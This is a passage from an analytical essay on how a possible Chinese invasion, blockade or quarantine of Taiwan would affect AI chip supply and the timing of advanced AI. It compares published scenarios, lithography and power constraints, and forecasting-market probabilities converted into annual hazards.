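*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates a Chinese invasion in March or November 2026. It bases these dates on the war in Ukraine, where forecasters began to expect the Russian invasion about six months before it happened. The author adds six months to two dates when Beijing might decide to invade. The first is September 2025, when Beijing might conclude that the United States was weak, and the second is May 2026, when it might recognise the importance of advanced AI. The war in Ukraine is a poor guide because Russia could send its army across a land border, and six months is a short time to prepare an invasion by sea.

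An online essay on Taiwan and AI forecasts mentions a much later shock, a Chinese blockade in 2034 in response to American cyberattacks on China's AI development. The essay seems to refer to the slower of two endings in romeo (2025), *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, whose author appears to be Dean. In this ending, AI systems match the best human programmers in 2032 but need about 18 more months to reach superintelligence. China takes a narrow lead by producing more compute and far more robots. The United States then sabotages China's AI work, and a year of sabotage on both sides grows into a war that China wins.

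China can outproduce the United States in this story because it has learned to make its own lithography machines. In 2023 a Chinese company announced a machine of a type that ASML had produced in 2008, so China was about 15 years behind. In the story, two Chinese programmes each spend over $10 billion a year, so in 18 months they match ASML's research spending from 2000 to 2024. China mass-produces machines for 7-nanometre chips by late 2027 and extreme ultraviolet machines around 2031.

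Money may not be enough for China to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. The 2032 story's writer also became less confident after talking to experts and now gives these dates, or earlier ones, a probability of about 30%.

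The timing of a shock therefore affects who gains from it. In 2027 China still depends on Taiwan for much of its AI compute, so both sides lose. By 2034, if China has its own advanced machines, a blockade would cut off American companies but leave most Chinese production running, which would give Beijing a stronger reason to impose one even without American sabotage.

### Gradual limits and other kinds of scenario

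In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, the supply of extreme ultraviolet machines limits growth in the world's AI compute. Measured by power capacity, growth slows from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold in 2031, when the total reaches about 370 gigawatts. Europe's share rises from 5% to 8% in 2028 and then falls back to about 5%, while China's rises from 11% to 15%. Measured in H100-equivalents, China's share is only about 5% today, because its chips need more electricity for the same work. Growth slows in this forecast because factories reach their limits, and nobody loses a supplier.

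The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures in which AI progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply. They combine six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. Whether compute will limit progress is one question under capability, alongside data and algorithms. Conflict appears as something AI competition might worsen, not as a possible cause of a chip shortage. None of the six uncertainties is a sudden loss of chips, although the office published the scenarios in June 2026, when memory was scarce and the Strait of Hormuz was still restricted.

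Policymakers can add a war over Taiwan to the scenarios themselves. The office recommends testing plans against unexpected events and says that the world could move from one scenario to another. But its two scenarios with slower AI progress are poor substitutes for a war. In one of them, Slow Burn, AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected, whereas a war would combine slower progress with a loss of almost a tenth of the world's output, by Bloomberg's estimate.

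Physical limits have a clearer role in the OECD's scenario of slower progress to 2030, but its hardware and energy shortages could come from fast-growing demand as easily as from a war.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a Plateau scenario in which data is the limit. Models hit a "data wall" by 2026, American investment stalls, and Europe gains by adapting smaller models to local needs. This has not happened. According to measurements cited by the Government Office for Science, the 50% time horizon of leading models grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

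Other scenarios treat access to chips as a political choice. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper describing two possible futures for 2028, and AI Productivity, a news site, reports that the difference between them depends on chip factories and export rules. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) builds four futures for the United States, China and Taiwan by varying how global trade policy develops and who leads in critical technologies. *The Geopolitics of the AI Relevant Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Schaub, Sreedharan and Zhang, 2024) reviews the implications of a Taiwan conflict and then describes four futures for 2040. By 2040, the industry could have replaced plants destroyed in the late 2020s, so scenarios set that late are better for studying lasting changes in the supply chain than for studying the years of shortage.

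| Scenario | Physical limit | When | Cause | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | None cut; China is short of chips | China debates an attack in 2026 and 2027 | The American lead in AI | United States |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | TSMC's plants | Late 2026 | A long-planned invasion, brought forward | China, briefly |
| *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* | Taiwan's chip output | March or November 2026 | American weakness or Chinese concern about AI | Depends on theft and how compute affects progress |
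| romeo, slower ending | Trade with Taiwan, apparently | About 2034 | American sabotage | China |
| Europe 2031 | Lithography machines | Gradually, to 2031 | Factories reach their limits | China's share rises |
| Government Office for Science | Compute, as one possible limit | By 2030 | Not specified | Varies by scenario |
| OECD, slower progress | Hardware and energy | By 2030 | Shortages | Not specified here |
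| Centre for Future Generations, Plateau | Data | 2026 | Models run out of useful data | Europe |
| Anthropic's two futures | Access to chips | By 2028 | Export policy | United States or China |

### Whether the lead times are possible

The power needs of *AI 2027* are close to the most the industry can build. Dean expected AI data centres worldwide to have 15 GW at the end of 2025 and 62 GW at the end of 2027. *Europe 2031* puts the figure at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, so chips are using nearly twice as much power as Dean assumed. If chips added since then draw what Dean expected, 700 watts per H100-equivalent in 2026 and 550 in 2027, a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 would need about 79 GW. The industry would have to add 22 GW in 2026 and 26 GW in 2027, close to the 25 GW of servers a year that memory production can support.

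The location is harder to explain, because Dean places 50 GW of the total in the United States by the end of 2027, while Epoch AI judged that more than 50 GW there was plausible by 2030. Given the wait for large transformers, most of the equipment for those sites would have had to be ordered by 2024. Developers with existing connections or their own generators could build faster, but a scenario that needs 50 GW by the end of 2027 has little room for a pause like the one in Texas.

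Europe 2031 checks its forecast of 370 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2031 against the number of lithography machines but not against electricity supply. About 700 machines could in theory support 780 to 870 GW of AI chips by 2031, and half of that is enough for the forecast. But even running at 60% of capacity, 370 GW of data centres would use more than 1,900 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres use in 2035 in the IEA's Lift-Off case. Capacity would also have to grow by about 57 GW a year on average, nearly three times the yearly additions of AI servers in the IEA's Base Case for 2030. Electricity supply would therefore probably limit this growth before lithography did.

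The forecast's alternative future has more realistic construction times. If Europe decided in 2026 to triple its share of the world's compute to 15%, most of the extra data centres would open in 2030 or 2031. That delay of four to five years is reasonable, except where a grid connection takes up to ten years.

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* allows four years or more for a new foundry, which matches the time TSMC needs for one plant. But both countries in the story want to replace TSMC's entire output at once, which would more likely take a decade. The story also has compute stop growing altogether, which is roughly right, because the plants outside Taiwan would probably add less than a tenth to the stock of compute each year.

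If a blockade came in 2034, the packaging and wafer plants planned for Arizona and Texas should already be running, provided they stay on schedule. American companies would still lose most of their supply if the United States made only about a tenth of the world's chips, as Jacobs expects for 2030. They could keep more of it if Washington built packaging lines and stockpiled memory before 2034.

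## How likely a Taiwan conflict is, and when

Scenario writers who include a Taiwan war put it in 2026 or in the 2030s, while most official warnings have pointed to 2027. Few of these dates come with a probability. Forecasting sites give probabilities for an invasion, and some also do so for a blockade. One can convert these to yearly probabilities and compare them with forecasts of advanced AI.

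### Why people expected 2027

On 9 March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that the threat to Taiwan would become apparent "in the next six years", according to Improve the News' *Will China invade Taiwan*. Analysts began to call the period up to 2027 the Davidson window. In February 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said that President Xi Jinping had instructed the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Pentagon said in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to GDN Online.

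These statements are about what China's forces could do by 2027. Many people took Burns to mean that China planned to attack then. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, contrasts that reading with the later American assessment. China has never publicly confirmed the order.

Davidson now says he hopes he was wrong, according to Xataka's *En 2021, un almirante lanzó una predicción sobre China que hizo temblar*. He argues that if China doesn't invade, the measures the United States and its allies have taken since 2021, such as moving missile units to the Philippines, may have worked. That makes his warning hard to test, because if 2027 passes without an invasion, it could mean that deterrence worked or that there was never a threat.

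### From 2027 to 2028

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) judged in its annual threat assessment in March that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. China does publicly tie unification to its goal of "national rejuvenation" by 2049. ODNI added that Chinese officials see a landing as extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure. The assessment does not rule out a quarantine or blockade that year. Some China experts called ODNI's judgement faulty, according to The Washington Times (2026).

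By October, US officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). One reason is Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which has left only Xi and one other active member on a military commission that used to have seven. China's exercises in 2025 were smaller than in previous years, and the officials think the army achieved less than it intended.

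The purge could raise the risk of war later. In *Where There Is No Will*, Hõbepappel (2026) thinks the depleted commission is unlikely to launch an attack, but considers the possibility that Xi removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an early attack infeasible. Zhang reportedly preferred 2035 as the target year. If he lost his post for doubting an early attack, Xi has removed an obstacle to war.

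The officials' other reason is Taiwan's presidential election in early 2028. Some in Beijing hope it will produce a friendlier government. If the Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term, and especially if President Lai Ching-te stays in office, the officials expect Beijing to more seriously consider using force. In late November, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, also spoke of 2028, according to il Giornale's *Navi da guerra, pontoni d’assalto e lo spettro dell’invasione*. He considers China "very prepared" despite the purge.

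*The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) argues that the 2027 narrative causes unnecessary panic. The expected date has moved later as it approached, so the new one deserves some suspicion. But an election is a better reason than an anniversary to expect trouble in a particular year, because its result could change what Beijing thinks it can achieve without force.

### Forecasts for each kind of coercion

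Most forecasts are about invasion. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) is a question on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions. In November 2025, the estimate for 2028 from 886 forecasters was 10%, down from 15% about two months earlier. The deadline appears to be the first day of the year named, so these figures cover an invasion up to the end of 2027. A related Metaculus question counts an invasion only once at least 1,000 Chinese troops have gone to Taiwan to bring the main island under Beijing's rule.

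Prediction markets have given higher figures. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, a copy of a market on Polymarket, where people bet real money, showed 13% in late July 2026. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030 from Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money. The essay calls 22% a little high and discloses a bet against it. In a similar Manifold market, *Will China attempt to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027?*, a limited conflict counts as "no", so China could stop Taiwan's chip exports for months without changing the result.

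Market prices may overstate unlikely events. At 13%, a trader who bets against an invasion pays 87 cents and collects a dollar if none happens. If the true chance is 5%, the trader's expected return is about 9% over 17 months, or 6% a year. That is a modest reward for locking up money that long, so few people will bother to push the price down to 5%. Orrery also describes the trading as thin.

Forecasts of a blockade are much higher. Metaculus users gave a "full-scale blockade" a 40% chance before 2030 and 70% before 2035 (*Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following years?*, 2023). Only about 90 people contributed, roughly a tenth as many as made forecasts about an invasion. An invasion would probably begin with a blockade, so the 40% should include most invasions.

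In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus forecast of a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the next six months. McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, describes informed opinion as split on the prospect of a forcible takeover in the next few years.

None of these questions covers a quarantine as a separate event. It would be hard to tell when one had started, because coast-guard patrols can gradually turn into inspections. One prediction market's blockade rules exclude the inspection of a single ship unless it is part of an enforced pattern that denies access, so a strict quarantine might count as a blockade there.

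China has already taken some of the steps a quarantine of Taiwan would involve. In the summer of 2026 it sent dozens of coast-guard ships to waters east of Taiwan to assert jurisdiction, according to World Journal's *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限*, which summarises a December report by the Asia Society. Chen warned in November that Chinese vessels could be rehearsing a quarantine, according to The New Indian Express' *Taiwan warns Canada’s Carney that deeper ties with China come with risks*. A quarantine is probably at least as likely as a blockade, because it costs less, is easier to call off and is less likely to start a war.

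### What the forecasts imply per year

Forecasts with different end dates are easier to compare as annual hazards, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the hazard is constant and the chance over *T* years is *P*, then

annual hazard = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

According to Manifold's figures, Taiwan has a 78% chance of reaching the end of 2027 without an invasion and a 63% chance of reaching the end of 2029 without one. If there is no invasion by the end of 2027, the chance of avoiding one in 2028 and 2029 is 0.63/0.78, or 81%. That works out to about 90% for each year, so the annual risk of invasion is about 10%.

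| Event | Date of forecast | Probability | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion before 2028, Metaculus | November 2025 | 10% | 5% |
| Invasion by the end of 2027, Polymarket | July 2026 | 13% | 9% |
| Invasion in 2028 or 2029, Manifold | 2025 or 2026 | from 22% to 37% | 10% |
| Invasion before 2035 if China does not renounce force, Metaculus | June 2026 | 41% | 6% |
| Blockade before 2030, Metaculus | November 2025 | 40% | 12% |
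| Invasion, blockade or attack within six months, RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 | 1% | 2% |

The long-range forecasts of an invasion fall between 5% and 10% a year, and RAND's figure suggests a lower chance in the short run. The row for 2035 comes from only 19 forecasters. All the forecasts were made before the news that US officials had become less worried about 2027.

A hazard of 3% a year from December 2026 gives a 10% chance of conflict before mid-2030. A hazard of 10% gives 31%.

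Both calculations assume that every year is equally dangerous, which is not what the US officials believe. Suppose the chance of war is 2% in 2027, then 3% a year if the opposition wins Taiwan's election or 12% a year if the ruling party wins. The chance of war before mid-2030 would be 9% after an opposition win and 29% after a ruling-party win. These inputs are invented, but they show that one election could matter as much as the difference between a 3% and a 10% hazard.

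A later war would also find the chip industry better prepared, because more packaging plants should open in the United States from 2028.

The hazards don't account for how long a conflict would last. A three-week blockade could count as a "yes" on Metaculus while reducing the world's computing capacity only slightly. The chance of a long halt in chip fabrication is therefore lower than the chance of a blockade, and no forecast gives it directly.

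### A war before advanced AI

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises AI forecasts for treating a Taiwan conflict as something AI would cause. China could attack before either government takes advanced AI seriously. It is building special landing barges and practising landings with civilian ferries. Its leaders may think their position will weaken as growth slows and the population ages, and Xi, who was 72 when the essay appeared, may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

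How much the criticism matters depends on when AI arrives. The table gives the chance of a war between December 2026 and each of several possible arrival dates.

| If advanced AI arrives | War first, 3% a year | War first, 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | under 2% | 5% |
| Mid-2030 | 10% | 31% |
| End of 2032 | 17% | 47% |
| End of 2035 | 24% | 61% |

Leaving out an unrelated war was reasonable when many people expected AI to take off in 2027, as the essay acknowledges. The omission is harder to defend now that some of the *AI 2027* forecasters have median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s. Someone confident of superintelligence before 2030 can still give the possibility of war less weight.

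Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so it makes more sense to give its arrival an annual hazard too. If *w* is the annual hazard of war and *a* is the annual hazard of advanced AI, and both are constant and small, the chance that war comes first is roughly *w*/(*w* + *a*). A 50% chance of advanced AI by the end of 2032 implies that *a* is about 11%. The chance that war comes first is then about a fifth if *w* is 3% and almost half if *w* is 10%, close to the figures in the table.

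The essay argues that forecasters should say when their forecasts leave out war, and should estimate how likely war is. Suppose a forecaster who assumes peace gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2032. If any war before then delayed superintelligence past that date, the chance would fall to 42% with a 3% annual chance of war and to 27% with a 10% annual chance. The actual drop would be smaller, because superintelligence might arrive before the war, and a short war might not delay it past 2032.

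A 2023 essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, estimates the risk from war separately. It multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. One of the ten is a 70% chance that war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, would not derail progress. The remaining 30% chance over 20 years works out to under 2% a year. That is well below the markets' figures for an invasion, but the estimate covers only wars that would stop AI from arriving in time.

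Critics replied that multiplying many factors together pushes almost any forecast towards zero, because people tend not to raise the later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. War has little to do with that dispute, since the total would still be only 0.6% without the war factor. A war in 2028 that delayed AI by five years would leave ten years before the 2043 deadline, so most of the 30% for war has to come from very long disruptions or from wars close to 2043.

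### Whether the AI race makes war more likely

AI has not yet had much visible influence on Beijing's timing. In the Asia Society report, the retired US Army officer David Finkelstein lists six possible reasons why China has not attacked: it prefers peaceful unification, it thinks time is on its side, it believes its present pressure is working, it fears the political consequences of defeat, it doubts its army's ability to fight, and the United States might intervene. None of these reasons concerns chips, but AI could undermine the second, because a government that expected to fall permanently behind in AI would no longer think time was on its side.

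*TSMC Risk*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC's plants, which it could do with missiles and without an invasion. The essay therefore recommends selling Nvidia chips to China and letting Huawei and other Chinese companies use TSMC, so that China would also lose if the plants were destroyed. It would still ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese plants.

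Destroying Taiwan's chip plants would stop new chips but leave the American stock, about seven times China's, in working order. If the United States already had decisive AI, an attack would come too late to remove it and would invite retaliation from a much stronger opponent. To gain anything, China would have to strike earlier, when it would be less sure that a decisive American lead was coming. That uncertainty probably lowers the risk of an attack, although governments have started wars out of fear of a rival's future strength.

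Keeping China dependent on foreign chips means selling it chips, which could shrink the American lead in compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". People who think the American lead is what keeps AI safe will not want to trade it for a lower risk of war, but the trade looks better to those who think the lead itself might provoke an attack.

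China may not accept the dependence anyway. Its regulators are weighing a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign chip plants, including TSMC's, according to *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Council takes this as a sign that Beijing does not want Taiwan for its chips. It argues that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted unification long before large language models existed. This is good evidence about motive, but if China no longer needed TSMC, it would also have less to lose from a war that destroyed the company.

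The United States is becoming more dependent on Taiwan. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers there, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first custom chip. ODNI expects Beijing to weigh whether the United States would intervene, so a larger American stake should make an attack less attractive if Beijing believes Washington would defend it. President Trump has weakened that belief by holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and calling it a "negotiating chip".

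AI could also change a war that began for other reasons. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes leaders who recognise the importance of advanced AI only after the fighting has started, then attack each other's chip plants and data centres. A war that began over an election in Taipei could then threaten the chips already installed on both sides. A blockade alone would leave those chips untouched.
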